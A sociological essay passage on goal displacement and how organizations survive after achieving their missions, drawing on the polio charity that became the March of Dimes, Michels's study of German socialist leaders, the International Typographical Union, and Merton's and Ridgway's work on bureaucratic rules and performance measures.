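# Goal displacement and the survival of organizations after their mission is achieved

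## What it means for an organization to lose or outlive its purpose

An organization can lose its purpose, when its members stop pursuing it but the organization continues, or outlive it, when they achieve it and carry on anyway. *Organizations*, a 1968 encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, recounts the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 study of the German socialists, who had not achieved socialism when their leaders traded radical aims for moderate ones to protect the organization from powerful opponents. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity that became the March of Dimes, achieved its purpose in 1955, when a polio vaccine developed with its money proved safe and effective. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how its leaders kept it going, first with a broad health programme and then with a mission to prevent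 birth defects.

The socialist leaders could still argue that socialism needed the party. The charity's leaders had to find a new use for the charity.

### Official and operative goals

Judging whether an organization has lost its purpose requires a way to identify that purpose. Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote the part of the 1968 entry that covers goals, distinguished two kinds. An official goal is the purpose that an organization's leaders state in its charter, annual reports and other public declarations. In a passage reproduced on the quotation website Quotewise, Perrow calls such goals "purposely vague and general". They leave out how members choose among ways of reaching a goal and which goal comes first when several conflict. An operative goal is the purpose that the organization's actual decisions and spending serve.

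*Goals, Strategies & Effectiveness*, a set of course notes from the University of North Carolina, distinguishes official goals, which serve mainly to give an organization legitimacy, from operative goals, which direct employees, guide decisions and set performance criteria. Leaders can therefore leave a charter alone for decades, because outsiders respond to it, while the organization's actual work changes. Perrow gives the example of a general hospital where control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. Its official statements changed only gradually, but its effective policies changed a good deal. Staff who had concentrated on poor Jewish patients came to serve middle-class Jews and gentiles, research became more important relative to teaching, and the hospital began programmes that competed with those of non-Jewish hospitals, which it had earlier avoided doing.

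Official histories can also simplify how an organization's mission changed. In its own history, the March of Dimes says that its president, Basil O'Connor, announced the prevention of birth defects as its new mission in July 1958. Baghdady and Maddock write that the programme he announced was much wider, including arthritis, viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system, and that the leaders narrowed it to birth defects only some years later.

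Operative goals are harder to establish. Perrow lists the kinds of evidence that researchers have accepted for a goal, including officials' statements, employees' questionnaires, observed behaviour, and inferences about what an organization contributes to society. Any end can also be a means to a further end, so researchers can treat whichever end suits their study as the goal. He concluded that a serious student of the subject cannot be certain what to call a goal. *The Concept of Organizational Goal* (1973), a paper in political science, is more hopeful, concluding that researchers can use existing methods to determine which operative goals an organization has and how much each one matters. This seems right for broad questions, such as which disease a charity spends its money on, but much less certain for questions about why its leaders spend the money that way.

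The 1973 paper also distinguishes transitive goals, which concern an effect on something outside the organization, from reflexive goals, which concern what the organization does for itself. Survival is a reflexive goal. Perrow classed it as a system goal, along with growth and stability, and warned that many propositions about such goals are close to tautology. Every organization we can study today, for example, has survived so far. He thought the useful question was what an organization will give up to survive. Survival-seeking, then, is conduct that keeps an organization in existence, whatever causes that conduct, and it is easiest to recognize when members give up something else they value for it.

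### Displacement and succession

Goal displacement occurs when something that began as a means to an organization's purpose, such as its rules or its own upkeep, replaces that purpose. The conditions for it exist in any large organization. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose theory of bureaucracy founded this line of research, observed that large organizations develop a separate administrative staff to maintain the organization itself, especially its lines of communication. This staff does not contribute directly to the organization's objectives, but the objectives would suffer without it. Displacement begins when maintaining the organization no longer serves those objectives.

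Writers have used the term more loosely than this. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* covers any exchange of an organization's founding goals for others, which often serve the interests of its employees. That definition would include the polio charity's openly announced change of mission, and it drops the link between means and ends that makes displacement a distinct idea. Perrow complained that many of the examples in the literature do not concern goals at all. In his view, officials had stuck to inflexible means that they should have changed, or had used inefficient ones, or the researcher had held them to an unrealistic standard. He added that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees felt free to discard the rules and interpret the goals for themselves.

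His objection suggests a test of whether an official would willingly drop a rule on learning that it no longer serves its purpose. If she would, she was using a poor means, and better information would solve the problem. If she would keep it anyway, the rule has become an end for her. Officials rarely face the question this plainly, so records seldom settle which is the case. This is one reason claims of displacement stay open to dispute for so long.

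Goal succession is the adoption of a new official goal after the old one is achieved or becomes irrelevant. It is public and can usually be dated, whereas displacement can happen without any change to the charter. The two can also coincide. Perrow pointed out that the polio charity's change in 1958 was a succession only from one point of view. If its real goal had been to research disease, to preserve the organization, or (following Michels) to keep its top executives in positions of prestige and power, then only the means changed. On either of the last two readings, displacement had already occurred and led to the new official goal. Choosing between the readings requires evidence of the leaders' operative goals from both before and after the vaccine.

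An organization can also persist without goal displacement or succession because its work never ends, as a town's fire brigade does. It is also not displacement or succession when members widen a goal they have not yet met. According to the March of Dimes, the polio charity's scientific committees investigated diseases that affected people in uniform during the Second World War, when a polio vaccine was still more than a decade away. The Young Men's Christian Association, another of Perrow's examples, took up new goals at several points while it kept to the same general work of serving individuals. Widening a goal can be unwise, and the additions can eventually crowd out the original goal, but until then the original goal still gives members a reason to keep the organization going.

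This vocabulary developed over about half a century, and Blau and colleagues trace most of the steps. Michels published his study of party leaders in 1911. Weber's writings on bureaucracy, which appeared in 1922, presented specialized staff, hierarchy and impersonal rules as the most efficient way to run a large undertaking. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "displacement of goals" to a notion implicit in Michels and applied it to officials who come to treat procedures as ends in themselves. Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a United States government agency, showed how officials who drew local opponents into the agency's leadership ended up revising its policies. Peter Blau found in 1955 that statistical measures of performance could make officials anxious and competitive, and that officials restored efficiency by consulting one another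 unofficially. Merton also identified the succession of goals, which David Sills discussed at length in *The Volunteers* (1957), his study of the polio charity. Sills's book came out a year before O'Connor's announcement, when the charity still faced the question of what becomes of volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. That question is central to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*.

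### Why an achieved goal is the most revealing case

While a goal is unmet, almost anything that keeps the organization alive can be justified as serving the goal. In *Oligarchy*, extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels reports this reasoning among the socialists of his day. They believed that socialism could be achieved only through organization, so even the most radical of them accepted that democracy inside the party should be sacrificed when it was incompatible with a strong organization.

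The argument may be sincere, and it may be correct, since a party with no funds and no members wins nothing. It may equally be a cover for protecting someone's salary. A leader devoted to socialism and a leader devoted to his own post will both guard the treasury and avoid provoking the police, so an observer cannot tell them apart by this conduct.

Once an organization achieves its goal, no one has reason to preserve it as a means to that goal. A leader who cared only about the goal would settle the organization's debts and close it, while one who also valued the organization itself would have reason to keep it going. If it continues, something other than the original goal must explain its survival. Researchers can therefore study what else sustains an organization after it achieves its goal, roughly as an experimenter removes one of two suspected causes to test the other.

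This inference rules out one explanation but leaves several others, some of which reflect well on the members. They may believe, as O'Connor did, that their trained volunteers and scientists would be useful against another problem. Survival is then a means again, to a new goal, and the question becomes whether members kept the organization to pursue that goal or chose the goal to keep the organization going. The order of events offers some evidence. According to Baghdady and Maddock, the polio charity's leaders first asked whether it had to go out of business, then listed health problems it might take on. That order fits better with choosing a goal to keep the organization going, though we would also expect it from people who sincerely thought a capable organization too valuable to waste.

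Achievement is also seldom complete. The vaccine prevented new cases of polio but did nothing for people the disease had already disabled, and the charity still owed hospitals for their care. Such obligations justify keeping an organization going for a time, shrinking as it pays its bills, but they do not by themselves justify a search for new diseases. Some goals can never be completed. An organization can finish its work against polio, but not the work implied by O'Connor's 1958 description of the charity as a "flexible force" in health. An organization with so broad a goal will never have to decide, as the charity did after the polio vaccine, whether to continue once its goal has been achieved.

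### What "nobody intended it" can mean

When the original goal no longer explains why an organization survives, its survival is still a consequence of what people do, and whether anyone wanted it is a separate question. Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, warned sociologists against confusing the conscious motives for conduct with its objective consequences, because the two vary independently. Saying that the organization has acquired a drive to survive that nobody intended can confuse them in this way. "Nobody intended it" can also be true in three senses, which call for very different explanations.

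In planned survival, members want the organization to survive and plan for it, even if its founders never intended it. Franklin Roosevelt created the polio charity in 1938 to fight polio, with no thought of what would follow. The charity outlived that purpose because O'Connor and his colleagues intended it to, and by the 1950s they were commissioning opinion surveys to find out what it might do next.

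In by-product survival, an organization survives because its members pursue jobs, status or routine. Blau and colleagues describe the theory of Chester Barnard, who wrote on management in the 1930s and saw an organization as a system in which participants contribute in return for inducements, such as pay. Contributions can continue as long as the inducements do, even if the original goal no longer needs them. Perrow cites William Starbuck's related observation that commitment to goals tends to be high in young organizations, but with time members find satisfaction in their social relations and worry less about changes in the goals. A clerk who comes for the salary and a volunteer who comes for companionship may have no wish to preserve the organization, but their combined aims still explain its survival.

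In unaimed survival, an organization lasts because of processes that its members' aims don't explain, even in combination. The main candidate is selection, in which a population of organizations changes because some last longer or are copied more, without any of them changing its aims. Imagine a hundred charities, ten of which happen to have received an endowment from their founders. Fifty years later, most of the survivors may be endowed, even if nobody in them cared more about survival than the people in the charities that closed. A visitor might wrongly conclude that charities learn to secure their own future. Outsiders can produce a similar result. Perrow notes that legislators may be content for a welfare agency to exist simply as evidence that they have made some effort, and may take no interest in how it does its work. Interviews with the agency's staff might never reveal this aim,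 because it belongs to the legislators.

An organization can survive in more than one of these ways at once, and each leaves different evidence. Planning produces minutes, surveys and budgets. Survival as a by-product becomes apparent when the inducements stop and members who professed devotion to the cause gradually leave. Selection can be seen only by comparing many organizations, including those that have closed, so even a thorough study of a single survivor cannot establish it.

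## How leaders come to depend on the organization they lead

Robert Michels (1876–1936) gave the best-known account of by-product survival in his study of the German socialists. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), he was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The party professed to run its affairs democratically and promised to govern Germany in the same way, which is why Hugo Drochon's *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy* describes it as a "state in miniature". The older conservative parties made no such promise. Michels reasoned that if a few leaders came to rule even the Social Democrats, a few leaders would come to rule any large organization, which is his iron law of oligarchy.

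His argument proceeds in steps from the size of the membership to a party that avoids risks to itself, and a reader can accept the early steps while rejecting the later ones.

### From unpaid delegate to salaried official

Michels argued that even a thousand members struggle to meet regularly in one place, and that no speaker of his day could make himself heard by ten thousand. Nor can so many people look into every dispute or prepare their own business. They have to appoint delegates, whom they control closely at first. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, the head of the league needed four-fifths of the vote to be elected, and representatives needed written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each of them would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Many early English trade unions filled posts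 by rotation or by drawing lots.

Choosing delegates by lot assumes that any member can do the work. Once delegates have to speak in public, bargain over wages and understand labour law, a union that draws lots will often choose badly. By Michels's time, candidates for union secretary had to sit examinations in legal knowledge and letter-writing.

The German party went further and trained its own officials. In 1906 it opened a school in Berlin for people who wanted party or union posts. The party paid the teachers, and local branches supported the families of students who gave up their wages to attend. Michels reports that of 141 students, 52 were already officials when they came, 49 found posts as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. He dates the figures to 1910–11, but they probably cover everyone the school had taught by then, since only 26 to 33 people attended each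 of the first three courses. Michels thought that such schools were creating an elite within the working class and widening the gulf between leaders and members, without anyone wishing it. His figures show only that the movement had become a way out of factory work for some of its members. They don't cover how those people behaved in office.

A socialist deputy gains expertise in taxation, foreign policy and committee procedure while the members who elected him are at work, and after some years they cannot easily replace him. Drochon lists other advantages that Michels saw in office. Officials know things that members do not, control the party's newspapers, can travel at the party's expense to argue their case, and have more practice at speaking and organizing.

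Michels treated threats of resignation as a sign of how indispensable leaders had become. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with the party's rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. This is weaker evidence than he supposed, because by his own estimate enrolled members made up between a tenth and a thirtieth of a socialist party's voters. Most of the people who re-elected the deputies were therefore not the members who had disagreed with them.

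Pay completes leaders' dependence on the organization. In the early days of German socialism, local party representatives kept their ordinary jobs, received at most a small temporary grant, and lived as their workmates did. By 1911 professionals had largely replaced them. According to Drochon, Michels thought that a worker who became an official rose to roughly the standing of a small shopkeeper, his children had a middle-class upbringing, and his interests moved away from those of his former colleagues. In his later article *Some Reflections on the Sociological Character of Political Parties*, Michels adopted Weber's view that a party seeks power partly to obtain "chances", including posts, for its active members.

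The 40 students who returned to manual work had never held a post, yet Michels says such people were apt to resent the party for encouraging their studies and then sending them back. An official who lost his post after ten years would also lose his income and standing, and might be unable to return to his old trade. A police ban, a strike that emptied the treasury, or anything else that could break up the party would threaten his living. He therefore has a reason to oppose such risks that an ordinary member does not have, even if he is unaware of it. When enough officials are in this position, the party stops being a means to socialism and becomes, in Michels's phrase, "an end-in-itself".

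### Technical necessity and the change in leaders

Michels attributed oligarchy partly to technical necessity and partly to a change in the leaders themselves. Technical necessity means that a large organization needs a few experienced people to run it, because it requires delegation, specialized knowledge and quick decisions. The leaders change as they leave their old work and spend years serving the party and earning their living from it. Michels gave technical necessity more weight, calling the indispensability of leadership the principal cause of oligarchy.

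Michels ranked changes in the leaders themselves below technical necessity as a cause of rule by a few, but they matter more for goal displacement. Technical necessity explains why a few people hold power, but not why they would use it to protect the party at the expense of socialism. An indispensable leader who remained devoted to socialism could risk the whole treasury on a general strike, and his expertise would help him persuade the members to agree. Michels's account of goal displacement therefore requires leaders' interests or loyalties to change.

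On Drochon's reading, Michels's leaders rule with the best intentions, but the logic of organization diverts them from those intentions. Drochon also calls their purposes selfish, because they put the survival of the party that pays them above everything else. Both descriptions can be true if a leader sincerely believes that whatever is good for the party is good for socialism. Michels expressed this belief by adapting a saying attributed to Louis XIV: the leader comes to think "Le Parti, c'est moi". If Michels was right, it would achieve little to ask leaders about their motives or to replace them with more principled people, who would soon depend on the party in the same way.

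Strikes can help separate the two causes, because the technical need for a strike leader ends with the strike. Michels discussed them in a chapter on syndicalism, the movement that wanted trade unions to take over the revolutionary role of socialist parties. Syndicalists held that strike leaders emerge from obscurity when workers need them. In *Les Partis Politiques*, the French translation of his book, Michels agreed, but replied that few return to obscurity afterwards and most use their new position to secure lasting power. He cited John Burns, who led the London dockers in 1889 and later became a government minister, and Aristide Briand, who made his name defending the general strike and became prime minister of France.

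The examples of Burns and Briand suggest that people come to value leadership for itself, but they fit the rest of Michels's argument badly. Both men rose by leaving the movement for government, so neither had much reason to keep a union alive to protect his own position. Leaders with good prospects elsewhere are the least likely to depend on the organization, so Michels's account applies best to officials without such prospects.

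### The German party in August 1914

In 1871 Wilhelm Liebknecht, speaking for a tiny socialist group, greeted the new German Empire with the slogan "not one man and not one penny". In 1914 the party's deputies in the Reichstag, the national parliament, voted for credits to fund the war. Steenson writes in *Not One Man! Not One Penny!* that the vote shocked socialists abroad and surprised most German officials.

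Michels added a chapter on party life in wartime to *Political Parties* (1915), the English edition of his book. According to Drochon's summary, he argued that the European socialist parties did not oppose the war, though their principles required it, because their own existence depended on the national states in which they had grown up. Michels wrote that a party that has become an end in itself cannot resist a state that acts with a determined will. His theory had led him to expect this sort of conduct, and three years before the war he had written that organization would make even the most revolutionary party conservative.

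The leaders had reason to fear the state. Several had helped found the party and lived through the anti-socialist laws. But the August 1914 vote has other possible explanations. Many Social Democrats were deeply attached to the German state, and the party had long come to terms with it in its daily work. The party opposed militarism but had no plan for keeping the peace and was unwilling to use force to prevent a war. Deputies who believed their country was in danger would have voted as they did whether or not they drew a party salary.

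To answer Charles Perrow's question from the previous section, what an organization will give up in order to survive, we need to know whether the deputies privately opposed the war. If they did but voted for it anyway, to save the party, they gave up their principles for its survival. If they supported the war, they gave up much less, and the vote is poor evidence that they were trying to save the party. Michels's argument depends on their private views, which the vote does not reveal.

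*The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* (Nettl, 1965) offers a different explanation of why the party turned inward. Political parties had only a limited role in imperial Germany, and the Social Democrats were unusually self-contained because they had a mass following but no power. If so, the constitution partly explains what Michels attributed to salaries and size, since a party with no prospect of governing has little to do except look after itself. Nettl's explanation is specific to Germany, however, and socialist parties in other countries also failed to oppose the First World War.

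Michels took sides in these events. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, he refused to support Germany in the war, moved to Basel in 1914 and had what must have been a painful break with Weber.

### Weber's objections

Michels dedicated the book to Weber, his mentor. In December 1910, Weber wrote to thank him for an advance copy, and the letter contained the earliest criticisms of the book. Drochon thinks they include most of the criticisms scholars make today.

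Michels had argued that organization leads to power and that power is always conservative. Weber replied that the power of the directors of industrial trusts had a revolutionary effect, as had that of the Jacobins, the radicals of the French Revolution. Michels could have answered that neither group was a modern mass party, but the Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, were harder to dismiss. In the preface to the second German edition, in 1925, Michels argued that Bolshevism was not a democratic movement. Even if he was right, this does not show that power is always conservative. Lenin's party had a restricted membership and a disciplined core of professional revolutionaries, so it was at least as oligarchic as the German party, yet its leaders carried out a revolution.

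Weber doubted that the interests of leaders and members had to conflict. Michels took from Marxism the belief that the working class was revolutionary, so he concluded that party leaders who settled for reform had betrayed the workers. But Drochon notes that many members wanted better living conditions more than revolution. If so, the leaders had moved closer to their members when the party replaced its official goal with one the members preferred.

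This objection rested on a different idea of domination, in which each side can dominate the other. Weber asked whether the shoemaker who made his boots was his master. In one sense the shoemaker was, because he knew how to make boots and Weber did not, but Weber also dominated the shoemaker by paying him. In the same way, members have power over the officials whose knowledge they depend on, because they pay the subscriptions and cast the votes.

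Michels acknowledged such pressure from below. He wrote that an old leader must stay in touch with the feelings of the masses, and that a party which cannot do without leaders can at least change them. But he held that when leaders give way, they usually do so to head off younger rivals, and that weaker leaders only pretend to submit. This makes his theory very hard to test, because it is confirmed whether leaders defy the members or obey them.

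Michels's experience of the party was also narrow. The historian Andrew Bonnell, whose 2011 article Drochon discusses, examined the branch in Marburg, the university town where Michels was active. He found that it was small and made up mostly of artisans and independent craftsmen. Michels stood for parliament in a nearby rural district and won 8.5 per cent of the vote. The Marburg branch also included many printing workers, who tended to defer to the university-educated men whose books they printed. Michels was one of those men, and he may have mistaken this local deference for a general law. Weber had already told him that workers in the big cities were more defiant.

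Gordon Hands (1971), in *Roberto Michels and the Study of Political Parties*, quotes Nettl's remark that the German Social Democratic Party had fewer than a hundred full-time paid staff in 1912, when it won four and a quarter million votes. Nettl thought it meaningless to call such a party bureaucratic in the formal sense. A small staff can still dominate a large membership, arguably more easily than a large staff can. But Michels's account of leaders' dependence requires a large number of people to earn their living from the party, and a hundred is not many. Michels may have had in mind a wider circle that included union officials, who by his account attended party congresses in great numbers.

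Michels also weakened his own generalization by attributing part of the German leaders' power to a national instinct for discipline and obedience. If Germans were unusually willing to follow orders, their party was a poor basis for a law about all organizations.

### Oligarchy without displacement

The phrase "iron law" sounds more rigid than much of what Michels wrote. Hands notes that it seems to occur only once in the book, in a chapter title. The English edition has the famous line "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but Drochon reports that the German original refers only to a tendency to oligarchy. Michels also accepted that education could make members better able to control their leaders.

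Whether even the weaker version is true depends on what "oligarchy" means. C. W. Cassinelli, an American political scientist writing in 1953, defined it as a situation in which the people in authority are free from control by those below them. He added that such leaders still cannot completely ignore what the lower ranks do and want. Researchers can investigate whether an organization fits this definition by looking for cases in which members tried to stop the leaders and seeing who prevailed.

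Michels often followed Rousseau in counting any separation between leaders and members as a loss of democracy. Cassinelli estimated that only organizations with fewer than a thousand members could meet that standard, so Michels's iron law of oligarchy is true of every large organization by definition. Hands suggests a less demanding test, under which a system of government is democratic if it has mechanisms that keep policy in line with citizens' wishes. A party led by a small group of salaried, long-serving experts could still pass that test.

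Oligarchy concerns who makes the decisions, while goal displacement concerns what the decisions are for. Michels treated the two together because he thought that leaders who escaped control would use their freedom to protect their positions. But an oligarchy can keep its original goal, as the Bolsheviks did under Lenin, when a small group ruled the party and remained committed to revolution. Goals can also be displaced without oligarchy. On Weber's reading, Germany's Social Democratic leaders were responding to their members when they abandoned revolution for reform. Members who have come to enjoy a party's clubs and welfare funds could likewise vote to put its safety before its purpose.

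Evidence for the iron law of oligarchy therefore does not by itself show goal displacement. Stronger control by members will keep leaders loyal to the organization's goal only if the members are loyal to it themselves.

### The typographers' union

The best-known exception to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union. Seymour Martin Lipset, a sociologist who studied under Robert Merton, noticed this in the 1940s. He, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed more than 400 members and published their findings in *Union Democracy* (1956). They regarded the union as the most democratic organization of its kind in the United States.

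The most unusual feature of the printers' union was its two internal parties, which competed for office. Michels had described German leaders who took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, so that ordinary members had no real choice. Among the printers, each party had a motive to expose the other's misconduct, and members who disliked the officials in power could vote for an organized alternative. Michels had also asked where a party could find substitutes for its leaders overnight. The printers always had them in the opposition, whose experienced leaders made the incumbents easier to replace.

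The printers also voted on important questions in referenda. Michels's argument from size does not rule this out, because ten thousand people who cannot meet in one hall can still fill in ballots. According to Drochon, Michels considered the socialist parties' attempts at referenda failures and blamed the members' incompetence and lack of time. The printers' referenda suggest that not every membership was limited in these ways.

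Officers of the printers' union earned little more than working printers did. An officer who lost an election could return to his trade without ruin, so he had less reason to cling to his post or to bend the union's policy to protect it. In *Les Partis Politiques*, Michels describes a similar remedy among early socialists inspired by the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, who thought that a shared way of life would guard against oligarchy. Carlo Cafiero, an Italian from a rich and noble family, gave his fortune to the movement and lived in poverty. Michels thought that the milder rules of his own day, such as a French resolution that deputies should spend their lives among their comrades, did little except encourage fanaticism. The printers' officers did not have to make a sacrifice like Cafiero's, because they had never acquired a comfortable life.

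Printers belonged to the same clubs and spent their free time together, so they could discuss union affairs and learn to run things in settings that the union's officials did not control. Their similar backgrounds made this easier. The union's history also helped, because the local unions that had founded the national one did not want to surrender their autonomy to it.

Lipset, Trow and Coleman largely accepted Michels's view that all organizations tend towards oligarchy, and asked what had held the tendency back in this union. We cannot tell from their answer which conditions mattered most, because the union had all of them at once. The two parties may have kept the officers honest, or they may have lasted only because defeated leaders had little to lose by leaving office. The social ties may have sustained both. Separating these causes would require studying unions with only some of the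 conditions, such as one with two parties but highly paid officers. Lipset had also chosen the union because it was an exception, so the study does not show how often such exceptions occur.

Working in a literate trade such as printing cannot have been enough by itself to make workers hold their leaders to account, because the Marburg printers deferred to educated leaders.

The printers' union shows that a large organization can keep its leaders under control, but it is an exception to only part of Michels's argument. Its purpose was to serve its own members, so whatever kept officers answerable to the members also kept them close to that purpose. Accountability to members doesn't guarantee this in a party that exists to transform society or a charity that exists to help people outside it.

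### Evidence from other unions

Hands cites H. A. Turner's 1962 finding that most British trade unions had not developed as Michels described, from small groups of equals into large bodies under professional leaders. Individual organizers such as John Burns and Ben Tillett had built many of them, and others grew by merging. These unions had strong leaders from the start. Growth and formal rules could therefore have given their members more influence, as the political scientist John May argued in 1965 about organizations in general. Only the early cotton unions and the mineworkers followed Michels's sequence, and those were the unions that kept a decentralized, federal structure.

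A union's size did not determine how many officials it employed. In a 1961 study quoted by Hands, Clegg, Killick and Adams looked for a pattern in the ratio of full-time officers to members and found that many factors had produced the original differences between unions. Tradition and habit then led each union to regard its own ratio as natural and to strongly resist changing it, even when circumstances had changed.

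## How rules and performance measures become ends in themselves

The British unions that clung to their old ratios of officers to members had come to treat an arrangement as right in itself. In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), Robert Merton had already explained how officials come to treat rules this way. Michels attributed displacement to what leaders stand to lose, but Merton's explanation applies to anyone who works under rules, including the most junior clerk. The officials he had in mind are mostly conscientious people who do what their employers trained them to do.

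### From discipline to ritual

Merton accepted most of Weber's account of bureaucracy. General rules save a superior from giving new instructions for every case. They bind the superior too, which protects subordinates from arbitrary treatment. The rules also let people who dislike one another work together, because each can predict what the other will do. Merton thought Weber had focused almost entirely on these benefits, and he set out to describe the drawbacks of the same arrangements.

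Merton argued that a bureaucracy runs well only if its officials behave predictably, and that this discipline depends on strong feelings, including devotion to duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's own authority. An organization therefore has to instil these feelings, and often does so more strongly than the work requires. Merton compared the surplus to the extra strength that an engineer designs into a bridge. The precaution is reasonable because a tax office cannot know which clerk will want to bend a rule, or when, so it teaches all of them to respect the rules all the time.

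Officials then become devoted to the acts that the rules prescribe instead of the organization's aims. Merton quotes a description of this shift: "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". It does no harm while the rules serve the aims. But nobody who writes a general rule can foresee every case, and in an unforeseen case the devoted official applies the rule even though it defeats the purpose. Merton concluded that the features that make a bureaucracy efficient in general also make it inefficient in particular cases. He doubted that officials would often notice this, because the rules had become symbols to them.

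Merton connected goal displacement with "trained incapacity", the American economist Thorstein Veblen's term for skills that turn into blind spots. He borrowed an illustration from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens learn that a bell means food and later answer the same bell when it summons them to slaughter. The chickens respond as they were trained to because the bell sounds the same, even though the situation has changed.

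Merton's main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. According to the report Merton quotes, officials held that he had broken his residence by going to the Antarctic with Byrd. He had travelled on a ship flying the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a base in a region the United States had some claim to. The naturalization bureau said it could not assume the base was American soil, because that would mean ruling on international questions outside its authority.

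The bureau's explanation weakens the example. A clerk who declared part of Antarctica American would be making foreign policy, and a sensible official could refuse to do that while sympathizing with Balchen. The case may therefore show only that the bureau's means were inflexible, as Perrow thought was true of many supposed cases of displacement. It would be displacement if the officials had also opposed changing the law to cover people in Balchen's position, but not if they would have welcomed the change and were only applying a rule they knew was badly drafted.

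### What careers reward

Merton also attributed much of officials' strong feeling about rules to the way bureaucracies organize careers. Officials expect to keep their posts for life, with regular raises, promotion by seniority, and a pension. Employers offer these terms so that officials will do their duty without regard to outside pressure. Officials adapt their thoughts and conduct to the prospect of such a career, and Merton thought this made many of them timid and over-concerned with regulations.

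Career rewards for following a rule reinforce that conduct, whatever its effect. For example, a ministry might introduce a form to ration coal and fail to withdraw it when the shortage ends. Clerks risk nothing by continuing to collect the form, but may have to explain themselves at their next review if they stop. Because the ministry still rewards them for collecting it, they have a reason to continue even if they no longer believe it does any good.

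This example covers two kinds of official whom Merton did not clearly separate. A devoted clerk collects the form because she thinks it is right to do so, and a cautious one because she fears the consequences of stopping. Their files would look identical, but if the ministry promised not to penalize anyone for dropping the form, the cautious clerk would drop it at once and the devoted clerk would need persuading. Only the devoted clerk has turned the rule into an end, since the cautious one follows it to protect her career. Merton gave illustrations but did not measure how common either kind is, so it is hard to say how much rigid conduct comes from devotion and how much from caution.

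Merton thought it "much too facile and partly erroneous" to attribute officials' resistance to change simply to vested interests. He gave more weight to pride of craft, which leads people to resist changes to their routines, particularly changes that others impose. He found the same pride among pickpockets, who delight in mastering the difficult theft from a victim's left front trouser pocket despite the risk. Officials can go further and come to regard a procedure introduced for purely technical reasons as morally binding, a process Merton called "sanctification".

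Rules can become ends in themselves without a self-interested elite or any wish to preserve the organization, and this can even endanger the organization. A leader who lives off the party, as Michels described, has a strong reason to drop a rule that puts the party at risk, whereas an official who regards the rule as sacred would keep it and let the organization suffer.

### Measuring the wrong thing

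An official judged by a performance measure can often choose her own methods as long as the figure rises. She therefore has less opportunity for ritual than an official who must follow rules, but she can still lose sight of the purpose. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarizes a 1956 article in which V. F. Ridgway collected cases of this. In one, managers judged public employment interviewers by the number of interviews they conducted, and the interviewers rushed through them and placed very few applicants in jobs.

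Ridgway also described investigators in a law enforcement agency who had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month, they picked quick, easy cases to meet it and delayed or ignored harder cases that were more urgent. Factory managers with a production quota likewise turned to the easy orders as the month ended, regardless of which orders customers had placed first. Other managers neglected repairs and maintenance to set monthly production records.

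None of these people had to value the figure for itself. An interviewer may know that a hurried interview seldom leads to a job, and she may dislike conducting it. She resembles the cautious clerk with the coal form, and she would probably change her conduct within a week if her managers began to count placements. The agency's operative goal has still changed, because its staff now spend their time producing interviews. An organization can therefore displace its goal even if none of its members personally adopts the new one. Managers can correct this faster than Merton's ritualism, because a measure is quicker to change than a devoted official's beliefs.

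Correcting a flawed measure is difficult. The management writer Peter Drucker recommended in 1954 that firms track many things at once, including innovation, profitability and workers' attitudes. Ridgway replied that this leaves each person to judge whether the gain from extra effort on one measure outweighs the loss on the others. Combining the measures into a single score with explicit weights can avoid that difficulty and make it less tempting to neglect one area for another. But when the United States Air Force used such a score, the results included lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication.

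Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports Ridgway's view that even when managers collect figures only for information, employees are likely to read them as defining the important parts of the job. This seems plausible, since an employee who sees her manager counting interviews cannot be sure that the count will never affect her.

Ridgway considered quantitative measures useful but objected to relying on them indiscriminately. His cases show that people can satisfy a measure while failing at the work it was meant to track, but not that the same people would have done better without a measure. To show that, a researcher would have to compare the employment interviewers with similar staff whose interviews nobody counted, or follow one office before and after it began counting.

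Measures can also set colleagues against each other, as Peter Blau found in his 1955 research, which included a state employment agency. Even when the measure is a good one, individual credit gives colleagues a reason to compete. Suppose an agency credits each interviewer with the placements she makes. She then has a reason to keep a promising vacancy to herself, even if a colleague is talking to someone who would suit it. Her figure may rise while the agency fills fewer vacancies. Interviewers who share what they know serve the agency better but give up some credit.

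Merton described less competition among officials than this because he assumed that promotion depended on seniority. When an agency adds individual performance statistics to such a system, seniority encourages staff to follow procedure and protect their colleagues, while the statistics encourage them to outdo those colleagues. Either incentive can draw effort away from helping applicants find jobs.

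### Why vague goals give way more easily

Some goals are much easier to displace than others. In *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, Warner and Havens (1968) linked displacement to how intangible a goal is, meaning how hard it is to observe whether the organization has achieved it. Community spirit and moral improvement, for example, cannot be counted the way cases of polio can.

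Members of an organization with a tangible goal find out when their methods fail. If a charity's vaccine does not work, children continue to fall ill, and the staff have to explain why. The staff of a charity that exists to improve young people's character can run the same classes for thirty years without learning whether anyone's character has improved. They can see only whether the classes took place, who attended and whether the accounts balance, so supervisors who want to be fair will judge them on these things. Members may also disagree about what good character requires, but they can all agree on rules such as starting classes on time.

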